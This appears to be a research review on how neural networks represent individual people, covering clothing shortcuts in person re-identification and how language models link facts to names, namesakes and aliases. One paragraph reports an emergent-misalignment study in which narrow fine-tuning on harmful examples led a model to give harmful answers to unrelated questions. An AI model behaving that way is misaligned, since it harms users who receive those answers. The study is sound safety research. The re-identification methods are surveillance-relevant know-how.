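Here H is the uncertainty that remains about Λ, and ε is a small number. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can measure it from any large region of the gas, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one region by measuring another. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any other variable that satisfies mediation must contain all the information in Λ. If two variables each satisfy both conditions, they determine each other. This is a reason to expect two learners that make the same predictions to arrive at the same concept.

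Individual people come close to meeting these conditions. Once we know that a photograph shows Barack Obama, the details of his face help little in predicting his name. The fit is imperfect, because a woman's married name and grey hair may both date from her later years, so they remain correlated even when we know who she is. Namesakes and twins also weaken redundancy, since different people can share a name or a face.

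With Ana's copy, the cues are no longer redundant at all, because the name indicates one woman and the face indicates the other. The theorem also doesn't determine what the variable would track in such a case. One network could have a variable for each living body, and another could have a variable for each continuing mind. If bodies and minds match perfectly in the data, the two variables determine each other and are equivalent under the theorem. The hidden-variable prediction is therefore about how a network organises information about ordinary people, and doesn't imply that the network will favour the mind over the body or the reverse.

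### Would training find it?

Training may not find a shorter explanation even if one exists. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with planets, whose motions all follow from one compact law of gravity. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not encountered. But when they trained it further to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems. A network might likewise identify people accurately with separate rules for celebrities, fictional characters and forum posters.

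In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this failure to the network's design. The earlier network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began with unrelated representations for neighbouring bins. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training. Their transformer then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. It represented Newtonian forces only when they also restricted it to the most recent positions. With a longer history available, it continued the curve instead. A similar effect is plausible when a network represents people. Carrying a representation of a person from one line to the next is less useful when the network can look up a name on every line than when there are long gaps between names.

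Pretraining, the initial training on a large and varied dataset, could greatly reduce the number of bits needed to encode the hidden variable. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned structure that shortens complex rules, although they did not test this. In the invented example, suppose pretraining has already supplied 45,000 of the deeper rule's 50,000 bits. The gap in length between the two rules falls to 4,000 bits, and the deeper rule wins after 800,000 examples if one in 1,000 is a separating case. If the deeper rule's remaining length falls below that of the surface rule, the deeper rule wins from the start, even without separating cases. Pretraining may also reduce the number of bits needed to use names, so the outcome depends on which rule it shortens more.

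Some evidence suggests that pretraining has this effect. Lovering and colleagues trained several pretrained language models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 datasets in which a misleading feature, such as sentence length, often agreed with the grammatical one. When the grammatical feature was easier to extract from a pretrained model, the model needed fewer examples in which the two features disagreed before it used the grammatical one.

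*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides more direct evidence about representations of speakers. Nadaf gave a language model with 14 billion parameters identical responses, but introduced the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Because the words were the same, the difference in the model's activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Further training on narrowly harmful examples normally made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, at a rate of 27.7%. Blocking this speaker pattern during the training reduced the rate to zero, so the training had evidently drawn on an existing representation of the speaker. However, that representation is of a kind of speaker rather than a particular individual, and the experiments used only one model.

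### What would count as evidence

A direct test would train a network on people whose name, face, path and memories always agree, then separate these cues one at a time. No published study appears to have done this, so the predictions about identity cues come from other experiments.

The closest design is in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021), which trained three types of network on pictures in which several cues always agreed. For instance, every object in the first class might be red, square and small. It then tested the networks on all the other combinations, and they relied far more on colour than on any other cue. The smallest network that could learn each cue alone had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender,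 then age. Many people share each of these attributes, so the experiment did not test how networks recognise individuals. None of the three attributes fully explained the networks' accuracy on faces, which suggests that the networks also used an unlabelled cue, and this could also happen in an identity experiment.

Two other studies address part of the problem. Metz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification*, studied four networks trained on 1.9 million whole-body images of 4,788 people. Covering the face reduced accuracy on most measures, and the networks could identify some people from the face alone. They had learned several cues that agree, not only the easiest one, but face and build are both bodily cues. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained language models on 1,200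 short dialogues stating what "I" refers to. Before this training, fewer than 1% of the models' answers treated an identical copy as the model itself. After it, the figure was 70% for models taught that they were their weights and 0% for models taught that they were one running process. This fits the idea that a pretrained model can adopt a criterion of identity with little training. But the dialogues stated the criterion, so the result doesn't show which one a model would infer from cues that agree. It also concerns the identity of the models themselves, not of people.

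Separate rules and a hidden variable should produce different patterns of errors. If a model's knowledge is tied to names, changing a name should disrupt its answers. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in 13 language models, replacing an entity's usual name with another of its names changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Differences in spelling disrupted answers least, while initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Sakata and colleagues also found that models answered less consistently about entities whose names vary a lot. These errors are only weak evidence for rules tied to names, because a model might have a hidden variable for the entity but fail to reach it from a rare name.

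Teaching a model something new would be a better test. Vafa and colleagues repeatedly gave networks small datasets with arbitrary labels and checked whether the networks extended each label to other inputs with the same underlying state. Researchers could treat people as the states by giving each person an arbitrary label, training a model to produce it from the face alone, and then testing the model with only the person's name or a description of their past. Transfer to these other cues would favour a shared variable over separate rules, and failure to transfer would favour the reverse. Some of the people should have no name anywhere in the training data, so that if a label carried over from their face to a description of their past, the name could not be what connected the two.

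## Do image models recognise the person or the clothes?

Person re-identification means finding the same individual across cameras. Given a query image, a system ranks a gallery of images from other cameras by how likely they are to show the same person. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the system ranks highest the images whose lists are closest to that of the query. The people in the test do not appear in the training data, so the network needs a general way of comparing appearances. The usual score is rank-1 accuracy, the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked image shows the right person.

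Market-1501, a standard dataset for person re-identification, contains 32,668 images of 1,501 people from six cameras. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification*, point out that the cameras recorded each person within a short period on a single day, as in other popular datasets, so each person wears only one outfit. Clothing therefore predicts identity almost as well as the body does, misleading only when two people dress alike, and a network could do well by relying on either. Researchers have since collected images of people who change their clothes, which separates the two cues.

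### Tests that separate clothes from bodies

*Learning Shape Representations for Clothing Variations in Person Re-Identification* (2020) tested networks trained only on images of each person in a single outfit. One widely used network, PCB, had a rank-1 accuracy of 93.2% on Market-1501. This fell to 13.6% when the queries were converted to greyscale and the gallery was left in colour. PCB therefore depended on colour, though not necessarily the colour of clothes, since greyscale also removes the colour of skin and hair. When a generative network recoloured only the clothes, PCB found the right person for 15.7% of queries. Flaws in the generated images may explain part of this drop, but a network designed to ignore colour reached 56.2% on the same images, so they still contained usable information about the body.

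Four other datasets include changes of outfit. Qian and colleagues built one of them, LTCC, from two months of footage from 12 cameras in an office building. It contains 17,138 images of 152 people in 478 outfits. A ResNet-50 trained on half of these people scored 58.8% when matches in any clothes counted, but only 20.1% when the match had to be in different clothes. Random guessing among the 75 people in the test would be right about 1% of the time, so the network had learned something besides clothing.

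*Person Re-identification by Contour Sketch under Moderate Clothing Change* (Yang, Wu and Zheng, 2020) introduced PRCC, a dataset with a simpler design. Each of its 221 people wore the same clothes for cameras A and B and different clothes for camera C. A ResNet-50 scored 74.8% when the clothes stayed the same and 19.4% when they changed.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes*, used the video game Grand Theft Auto V to change characters' clothes without changing the characters. Their dataset, VC-Clothes, contains 512 characters with one to three outfits each. No character changes outfit between cameras 2 and 3. PCB scored 94.7% when the researchers trained and tested it on this pair, and 62.0% on cameras 3 and 4, where the outfits differ.

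The fourth dataset, CCVID, consists of video. Gu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only*, took 2,856 sequences of 226 people walking, with two to five outfits per person. They also trained a ResNet-50 on each of the four datasets, using an ordinary loss that rewards only the correct identity:

| Dataset | Clothes unchanged | Clothes changed |
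|---|---|---|
| PRCC | 99.8% | 45.6% |
| VC-Clothes | 94.5% | 74.2% |
| LTCC | 65.5% (matches in any clothes) | 28.1% |
| CCVID | 78.3% (matches in any clothes) | 77.3% |

The LTCC figures understate the effect because the left-hand score includes some matches in changed clothes. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the two kinds of match separately. A network with Gu and colleagues' improved training scored 81.5% with unchanged clothes and 39.8% with changed ones.

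CCVID is the exception, with almost no drop. The gap is also small (65.0% against 63.1%) when the network receives only the first frame of each test video, so access to motion doesn't explain the result. Most frames show one person walking alone, so faces and builds may be clearer than in surveillance footage.

A drop in accuracy shows that a network does worse when it can't use clothing to identify someone. It doesn't show that the network would rely on clothing over other cues when clothing suggests the wrong person, which can happen only if somebody else in the gallery is wearing similar clothes. Xiao and colleagues show such cases from PRCC, in which a network designed for unchanged clothes matched the query to a different person in similar clothes. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

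### Why clothing is the easier cue

Wan and colleagues note that clothes cover most of the body. Faces are small and often turned away, and a face detector found one in only 80% of the VC-Clothes images. Qian and colleagues consider the faces in standard surveillance datasets too blurred to be useful.

Clothing is also an easy cue to extract. Yang and colleagues compared colour histograms, which count the pixels of each colour and ignore where they are. Two images of a person in the same clothes had similar histograms. After the person changed clothes, their histogram looked more like that of a stranger in similar clothes. A network can therefore match outfits with almost no analysis of shape.

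Recognising someone's build takes more steps than recognising their clothes. Qian and colleagues' network locates 13 points on the body, such as the shoulders and hips, then compares every pair to work out the body's proportions. These measurements also change with posture and camera angle.

To test how much each part of the picture contributed, Gu and colleagues cut the top two sevenths and the bottom seventh off the PRCC test images, removing the head and feet. Their ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 96.7% when people wore the same clothes, and from 45.6% to 18.7% when they had changed. The clothed part of the body was therefore nearly enough to identify people in the same clothes, but more than half of the network's success after a change depended on the head and feet. The feet may have helped because most people in PRCC kept the same shoes when they changed clothes.

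### A loss that penalises clothing information

Gu and colleagues then changed the training to discourage the model from relying on clothing. Their method, the clothes-based adversarial loss, requires a label for every outfit. Each of a person's outfits is a separate class, and two people never share a class, even if they are dressed identically. Each round of training has two steps.

In the first step, a classifier learns to name the outfit from the network's features (the list of numbers for an image), while the network itself stays fixed. The classifier gives outfit j the probability

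p(j) = e^(f·φⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(f·φₖ/τ)

where f is the list of features for the image, φⱼ is the classifier's template for outfit j, and τ is a constant that the researchers set to 1/16. Both f and φⱼ have length 1, so their product f·φⱼ is larger when the image resembles the template.

In the second step, the classifier stays fixed and the network changes. The network continues to learn identities in the ordinary way, but its loss now has an extra term:

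L = −Σ_c q(c) · log [ e^(f·φ_c/τ) / (e^(f·φ_c/τ) + Σⱼ e^(f·φⱼ/τ)) ]

Here c runs over the outfits of the person in the image, and j runs over everyone else's outfits. If the person has K outfits, the weight q(c) is 1 − ε + ε/K for the one they are wearing and ε/K for each of the others. The researchers set ε to 0.1, so for someone with two outfits the weights are 0.95 and 0.05.

Suppose a woman wears a red coat in one image and a blue shirt in another. The loss is lower if the features of the red-coat image resemble the templates for both outfits. Features that encode the red of the coat move the image away from the blue-shirt template, so training weakens them. Features that encode her face or build fit both templates, so training strengthens them. The denominator for each outfit leaves out her other outfits, so telling them apart does not lower the loss.

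The simpler method of training the network to make the outfit classifier fail would also remove information about identity, because an outfit label identifies the wearer. When Gu and colleagues tried this on LTCC, accuracy with changed clothes fell from 28.1% to 9.2%.

Their own loss raised it to 40.1%. It also improved the results with changed clothes from 74.2% to 85.8% on VC-Clothes, and from 77.3% to 81.7% on CCVID. The PRCC results are especially informative because the researchers also trained a version of the network to recognise outfits:

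| Training on PRCC | Clothes unchanged | Clothes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Identities and outfits | 99.5% | 33.1% |
| Identities only | 99.8% | 45.6% |
| Identities, with the adversarial loss | 100% | 55.2% |

The three networks perform almost identically when people's clothes stay the same, but they depend on clothing to very different degrees. This difference shows up only in cases that separate the person from the clothes.

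The method can make better use of variation in outfits, but only if the training data contains some. If everyone in the training set has a single outfit, K is 1 and the outfit classes are the same as the identity classes. The extra term then becomes another ordinary identity loss and no longer discourages the model from using clothing.

### How much of the gap remains

*MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) reports some of the best results so far. Its method fills each training batch with people whom the network finds hard to tell apart, and tends to pick two very different outfits for each person. When people had changed clothes, it reached 74.5% on PRCC and 60.9% on LTCC, compared with 74.3% and 58.2% for the best 2025 results in the paper's comparison, so progress on PRCC has nearly stopped.

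| Method | PRCC, unchanged | PRCC, changed | LTCC, any clothes | LTCC, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, 2022 | 99.8% | 45.6% | 65.5% | 28.1% |
| Gu and colleagues, 2022 | 100% | 55.2% | 74.2% | 40.1% |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2026 | 100% | 68.0% | 81.3% | 53.6% |
| Nir and colleagues, 2026 | 100% | 74.5% | 93.8% | 60.9% |

On PRCC, the gap between accuracy with unchanged clothes and accuracy with changed clothes has shrunk from 54 points to about 26. Accuracy with unchanged clothes was already close to 100%, so any progress on that dataset had to narrow the gap. On LTCC, accuracy with changed clothes has more than doubled, but accuracy with unchanged clothes has risen almost as much, so the gap has only shrunk from 37 points to 33. On the computer-generated VC-Clothes, Xiao and colleagues' network scored 95.7% with unchanged clothes and 89.8% with changed ones, a gap of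 only about 6 points.

Much of the improvement comes from better networks rather than from special treatment of clothing. Nir and colleagues list results for EVA-CLIP, a network pretrained on general images. Before any training on re-identification, it scored only 15.0% on LTCC with changed clothes. Ordinary identity training raised this to 54.6%, compared with 28.1% for the ResNet-50. This fits the suggestion that pretraining shortens the description of deeper rules, but EVA-CLIP is also a much larger network than the ResNet-50.

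A network trained to reason before matching images has the same difficulty. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports that its mean average precision, a measure of how highly all the correct images rank, was 92.5% on Market-1501 but 46.2% on PRCC with changed clothes. Nir and colleagues' network reached 70.0% on the same PRCC test.

Not all of the remaining gap is a fault. Unchanged clothes provide real information, so even an ideal system would do better with them. Xiao and colleagues' network receives a short text stating whether the clothes have changed, and uses them accordingly. On LTCC, the wrong text lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points when clothes had changed and by 2.1 points when they had not. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification with Feasibility-Aware Intermediary Matching*, use clothes as a bridge. If the face in a query is hidden, their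 system looks for a clearer image of someone in the same outfit, then uses the face in that image to find the person in other clothes. (A tracker can make a similar link by following someone's movements.)

### Faces and hair

Face-recognition networks learn from more varied pictures of each person. MS-Celeb-1M, for example, is a large collection of celebrity photographs from the web that shows the same person on different occasions, with different clothes, hair and lighting. Wan and colleagues applied a ResNet-50 trained on this collection to the faces in VC-Clothes. It scored 63.5% on the test that allows matches in any clothes, compared with 90.5% for a network that used the whole body. On LTCC, Qian and colleagues added face images to a ResNet-50, but its accuracy with changed clothes rose only from 20.1% to 22.1%. A face network helps little if the faces are blurred or turned away.

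Models do better on sharper photographs, such as those in Celeb-ReID-light, a dataset of celebrities in which nobody appears twice in the same outfit. Nir and colleagues report that EVA-CLIP, without any training on re-identification, scored 57.7% on this dataset and 39.3% on PRCC. Their own method reached 77.2% on Celeb-ReID-light. However, EVA-CLIP's training data may have included pictures of some of these celebrities.

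Face recognition systems usually crop the picture to the face before the network processes it, which removes most of the clothing. A face network may therefore ignore clothes because they are missing from its input rather than because it has learned that they are unreliable. This makes the contrast with face recognition an imperfect test of how variation in the data affects which cue a network uses.

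Cropping does not remove all the surface cues. Wan and colleagues extended each face box by 15 pixels on every side, which probably let in some hair and background. We can't tell from their scores whether the network relied on the eyes, the jaw or the hairline. Finding out would require changing these features one at a time.

More evidence about hair comes from whole-body networks. Gu and colleagues found that their loss made the network respond more to both hairstyle and body shape. Xiao and colleagues trained their network to represent identity separately from clothes, yet some of its identity representations clustered by long hair, gender or posture. *MSP-ReID* (2026) describes a network designed to cope with changes of hairstyle too. It scored about ten points higher than Gu and colleagues' method on PRCC with changed clothes, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hair. Hairstyle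 is a surface cue, and a network that can no longer rely on clothes may use it instead.

### Variation in the data as a cause

Comparisons between datasets cannot prove that varied clothing changes the cue a network uses, because datasets also differ in cameras, lighting and image quality. The VC-Clothes dataset allows a better-controlled test. Wan and colleagues trained one network on cameras 2 and 3, where each character has a single outfit, and another of the same design on all four cameras. The second network scored one point lower when clothes were unchanged (92.9% against 93.9%), but almost 28 points higher on the full test, which includes changed clothes (90.8% against 63.1%). However, it also had more training images and had learned from every camera in the test, which may explain some of the gain.

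Another experiment removes most of this problem. Wan and colleagues started with networks trained on cameras 3 and 4, then added the images from one more camera. Camera 1 showed each character in a new outfit, whereas camera 2 repeated the outfit from camera 3. The test always used changed clothes on cameras 3 and 4:

| Network | Original training | New outfit added | Repeated outfit added |
|---|---|---|---|
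| ResNet-50 | 36.4% | 38.8% | 36.7% |
| MDLA | 59.2% | 63.5% | 55.1% |
| PCB | 62.0% | 66.3% | 57.5% |
| Part-aligned | 69.4% | 69.4% | 64.1% |

New outfits helped three of the four networks, but repeated outfits made three of them worse, so more data did not help by itself. The repeated outfits added pairs of images in which clothing reliably indicated identity across cameras, making clothing more predictive in the training data. This is good evidence that variation in clothing affects which cue a network relies on, although each score comes from a game with a limited number of characters.

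Training on people who change their clothes does not guarantee that a network will learn to recognise bodies. The people in LTCC who change clothes have about five outfits each, yet the ordinary ResNet-50 still failed on most queries with changed clothes, possibly because its training set contained only 77 people. A network can memorise a few hundred outfits, as with the famous namesakes in the earlier calculation, and learn that a red coat and a blue shirt both indicate the same woman. Memorising outfits is enough to identify the people in the training set, but it does not help the network recognise new people.

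Clothing becomes a poor guide to identity when one person wears many outfits, and also when many people look alike. In Nir and colleagues' experiments on PRCC, every training batch already showed each person in two outfits. Favouring more dissimilar outfits raised accuracy only from 67.1% to 67.5%, which could be due to chance. Favouring different people who looked alike raised it to 72.0%, and doing both raised it to 73.6%.

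The networks also seem to stop relying on a cue only if it varies between images of the same person. Gu and colleagues found that their ordinary network responded strongly to people's faces, shoulders and shoes. They attribute the response to shoes to training images in which most people changed their clothes but kept the same shoes. More varied footwear would probably weaken that cue, just as more varied clothing weakened the other clothing cues. But everyone in these datasets keeps the same body, so nothing in the training would reduce a network's reliance on it.

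## Do language models organise what they know about people by name?

In text, a name usually identifies a person, much as an outfit does in photographs taken on a single day. A language model could therefore organise what it learns about people by name, or by the kind of hidden variable described earlier, with the name as just one way of finding it. Researchers can distinguish these two arrangements only by looking at namesakes and aliases.

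### A hundred thousand invented people

To organise facts by name, a model has to connect them to the name rather than to the sentences in which they appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models* that this does not happen automatically. For their controlled experiment, they invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject studied, employer, and the employer's home city. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing every sentence from about 50 templates. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta.

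Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small language model from scratch on only these biographies. They then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it learned to answer questions like "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they asked it about the other half. It had been trained on their biographies but not on any questions about them.

With one biography per person, the model learned the texts almost by heart. It predicted the first token (a word or part of a word) of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, failed as well. What made the difference was variety:

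| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but reordered | 70% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations while the network is kept almost entirely fixed. If a probe can read someone's employer from the activations at some point in the text, the network has already made that information available there. They placed probes just before each of the six attributes in each biography and had every probe predict all six.

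In the model trained on single biographies, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta". A question that gave only Anya's name left out most of what the model needed. In the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies, probes read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. Other probes received only the full name, and their accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions.

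A likely reason is that in a fixed text, the sentences before the employer predict it as well as the name does, so nothing in training favours the name. When the sentences appear in several orders, the employer sometimes comes first, and the name is then the only clue. Allen-Zhu and Li found further support for this when they shuffled the sentences in each biography but always kept certain ones together, such as the university followed by the subject. The model predicted the subject much better after the university had appeared, so it had linked the subject partly to the university as well as to the person.

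The name is the more abstract cue here, although it is a surface cue in most of the cases discussed so far. The shortcut is the wording of one particular text, and varying that wording weakens the model's reliance on it, much as new outfits weakened image networks' reliance on clothing. But the experiment can't show whether the model organises facts by name or by individual, because every invented person has exactly one name and no two share a name.

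Varied biographies of some people also led the model to store facts about other people by name. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, with five varied biographies each, to the training data. Accuracy on the first group, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the further training included no questions about them. Adding ordinary books and encyclopedia articles instead did not have this effect. If the same holds for real training data, the many differently worded accounts of famous people may teach a model how to store facts about obscure ones.

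These were small models trained on artificial data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the training data from the start, a model given only one biography per person answered 86.6% of the new questions correctly, so the failure also depended on the order of training. The experiment is best read as showing how a name can become the key to a set of facts, rather than as measuring how today's models perform.

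### Shared names and changing names

Real text contains namesakes and aliases. To produce the clustering scores reported earlier, Sakata and colleagues averaged each model's activations over all mentions of each of 7,877 entities, such as people, places and teams. They then assigned every mention to the nearest average, and the mentions assigned to the same average formed a cluster.

Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that end up in that entity's own cluster. Suppose there are ten mentions each of Barack and Michelle Obama, and that two of Barack's fall closer to Michelle's average. His cluster contains eight mentions, all of them his, so its purity is 1, but it has captured only eight of his ten mentions, so its inverse purity is 0.8. Her cluster contains twelve mentions, of which ten are hers, so its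 purity is 0.83 and its inverse purity is 1. Low purity means that different people have run together, and low inverse purity means that one person has been split up. A single score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · purity · inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

This gives 0.89 for Barack and 0.91 for Michelle. Sakata and colleagues then measured how the score changed as the names became harder. For shared names, difficulty depended on how evenly a name was divided among its bearers. For entities with several names, it was the average proportion of characters that must change to turn one name into another. The overall scores summarise performance over the whole range of difficulty. The scores for shared and varied names come from different datasets, so the lower scores for varied names do not show that aliases are harder than namesakes.

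For comparison, the researchers also scored FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers whatever the context. It reached 0.35 for shared names and 0.61 for varied ones. A representation of spelling and general word meaning therefore goes some way towards matching aliases but does poorly with namesakes. In Llama-2 7B, which has 32 layers, the two scores changed in different ways on the path from input to output:

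| Layer | Shared names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 32 (output) | 0.88 | 0.64 |

At the input, the model has little more than the name, so mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the American state are mixed together. By layer 8, the model has used context to separate them. The representations of different names for one entity also become more similar by layer 8, but then become less similar again. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may interfere in the later layers. This is plausible, since the next word can depend on which name the writer used. If so, the model comes closest to representing individuals about a quarter of the way through its layers, and its later layers are more sensitive to wording.

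The grouping breaks down when an entity's names look very different. Scores fell noticeably for all five models once more than about 80% of the characters differed. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 on such entities, which include the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. The confusion also seems to make the model's answers less consistent. When the researchers asked it for facts such as the year an organisation was founded, its most common answer made up 71% of its answers if the organisation's names were similar, and 39% if they were very different.

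Sakata and colleagues reduced the activations to 20 dimensions with a method that looks for the directions that best separate known groups, which inflates the scores somewhat. They also tested more directly whether Llama-2 13B can use the information. For example, they inserted the activation for a mention of San Diego into a new prompt in place of the letter X, and asked whether X referred to San Diego or San Francisco. The wrong option was always the entity with the most similar representation. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so it could make some use of the information. It did only slightly better on entities with better-separated representations, with a correlation of 0.18.

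### Two people called Oghul Qaimish

All of the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. The most informative test of current models uses names from the history of the Mongol Empire. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) collected the names of 84 people from sources in several languages and scripts. One ruler's name can look entirely different in two traditions, while two people with different relatives and dates both appear as "Oghul Qaimish". The models had to decide whether two names referred to the same person, with the option of answering that the case was ambiguous.

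Chen and Zhang asked the same 108 questions in three ways: with the names alone, with short descriptions of each person from the historical sources but no names, and with both. The descriptions included details such as dates, family and office, but left out the person's other names and any statement that two names were equivalent. Half of the pairs referred to a single person.

| Model | Correct from names alone | Abstained on names alone | Correct from descriptions alone | Correct from both |
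|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.4% | 64.8% | 87.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.5% | 93.5% | 80.6% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.6% | 95.4% | 92.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4% | 79.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 0% | 94.4% | 88.0% |

The low scores in the first column should be read with care because abstentions count as errors. Luna, Sol and Gemini never gave a wrong answer from names alone, and abstained when they were not confident. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open-weight model, always answered, and a quarter of its answers were wrong.

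Five of the pairs consisted of different people with exactly the same name. From names alone, the five models got none of these 25 decisions right, but their failures included both abstentions and mergers. Luna, Sol and Gemini must have abstained every time, because their only errors were abstentions. Qwen never abstained, so it must have merged all five pairs. Terra gave only three wrong answers in the whole set, so it merged at most three pairs. When the models also had the descriptions, they got 24 of the 25 right, and Sol abstained on the other.

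This amounts to a cue-conflict test, because the identical names suggest one person and the life histories suggest two. Every model followed the histories in nearly every case. Once they had the descriptions, all five models also correctly identified all 54 pairs of aliases, in which two different names belonged to one person.

Names could still mislead the smallest model, Qwen. Given both names and descriptions, it made 13 errors, all of which merged two different people. Adding the names to the descriptions had introduced ten of these errors and corrected three others. In four of the ten new errors, Qwen noted in its written explanation that the two people's roles, dates, places or families conflicted, but still answered that they were the same person. The overall fall in accuracy from 94.4% to 88.0% could be due to chance, but the errors were all false merges, which suggests that similar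 names were outweighing the other evidence. The four larger models did 6 to 19 points better with the names than without them.

The result for namesakes rests on only five pairs with identical names. The task was also easier than in everyday use, because the model was asked outright whether two people were the same and was given the relevant facts. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a John Smith usually doesn't mention that other people share the name, so the model has to detect the ambiguity without being prompted.

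### From a description back to a name

Another weakness of filing by name is that it is hard to look up someone whose name you don't have. A model that has learned from its training text that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone may be unable to complete the sentence "Mary Stone's husband is". Lukas Berglund and colleagues called this failure the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it more exactly as the failure of a model that has learned that A stands in relation R to B to produce A when given B and the inverse relation R⁻¹. The inverse has to be valid. "Anya admires Ben" does not imply that Ben admires Anya, so a model that doesn't make that inference has made no mistake.

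Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in a companion part of *Physics of Language Models*, give an extreme example using the invented biographies. They asked models to name the person with a given birth date, birthplace and other attributes. Accuracy was nearly zero whatever the model's size or training method, unless the training texts had put the attributes before the name. Even models that could state everyone's birthday when given a name could not identify people from their attributes.

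*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the reversal failure to the order in which a model reads and predicts words. It argues against the explanation that such models don't understand inverse relations. In experiments where the researchers controlled all the training data, models that had seen facts in both orders were almost equally accurate in both directions.

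Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the reversal curse to the step between names and individuals. They trained networks on invented facts about invented entities. In one version, each entity had its own symbol instead of an ordinary name. A standard network learned to reverse facts well, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means that it always ranked the right answer first. In another version, each entity had a two-part name, like a first name and surname, and many entities shared each part. Standard networks then got no reversals right.

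Wang and Sun propose two causes. One is that a network represents Tom Smith differently when it has just read his name and when it is about to produce it, so what it learns in one role does not carry over to the other. The second applies directly to namesakes. Let a and b be a network's representations of two people, and let α and β be the patterns of activity that their names produce one step earlier. In a simplified layer, one step of training changes the first person's representation by

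Δa = −η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) · ∂L/∂b

where L is the error and η is the learning rate. The first term is the correction that person a needs. The second is a correction meant for person b, which spills over in proportion to α·β, the overlap between the two patterns. If the names have nothing in common, the overlap may be close to zero. If they are alike, some of what the network learns about one person also alters what it has stored about the other.

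To test this, Wang and Sun built a modified network that predicts an entity's internal representation instead of the words of its name. It could reverse facts, but it got worse as more entities shared each part of a name. In the deeper versions, performance fell almost to zero when 20 entities shared each part. Adding a special memory layer, which in effect gave every full name a separate entry, restored much of the lost performance. Wang and Sun point out that this works only because each name in their data belongs to exactly one entity, and that it would hinder learning where one thing has several names. It would be the wrong fix for real people, because it would give an alias a separate entry and merge two people who share a full name.

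In current models, the reversal curse has shrunk to a modest effect. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked that a model had stored a fact by having it complete the fact in its original context, then asked about the fact in both directions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. Letting the model reason before answering reduced the gap from 9 points to 2.

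When the models could choose from a list of possible answers, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were slightly easier. So the models had a usable link from the description to the answer, but had difficulty producing the answer unaided. Calderon and colleagues compare this to a word on the tip of the tongue. A similar pattern appeared with obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, close to the 99.5% for the most visited. Without reasoning, though, it could recall only 63.3% of the facts it had stored from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% for the most visited.

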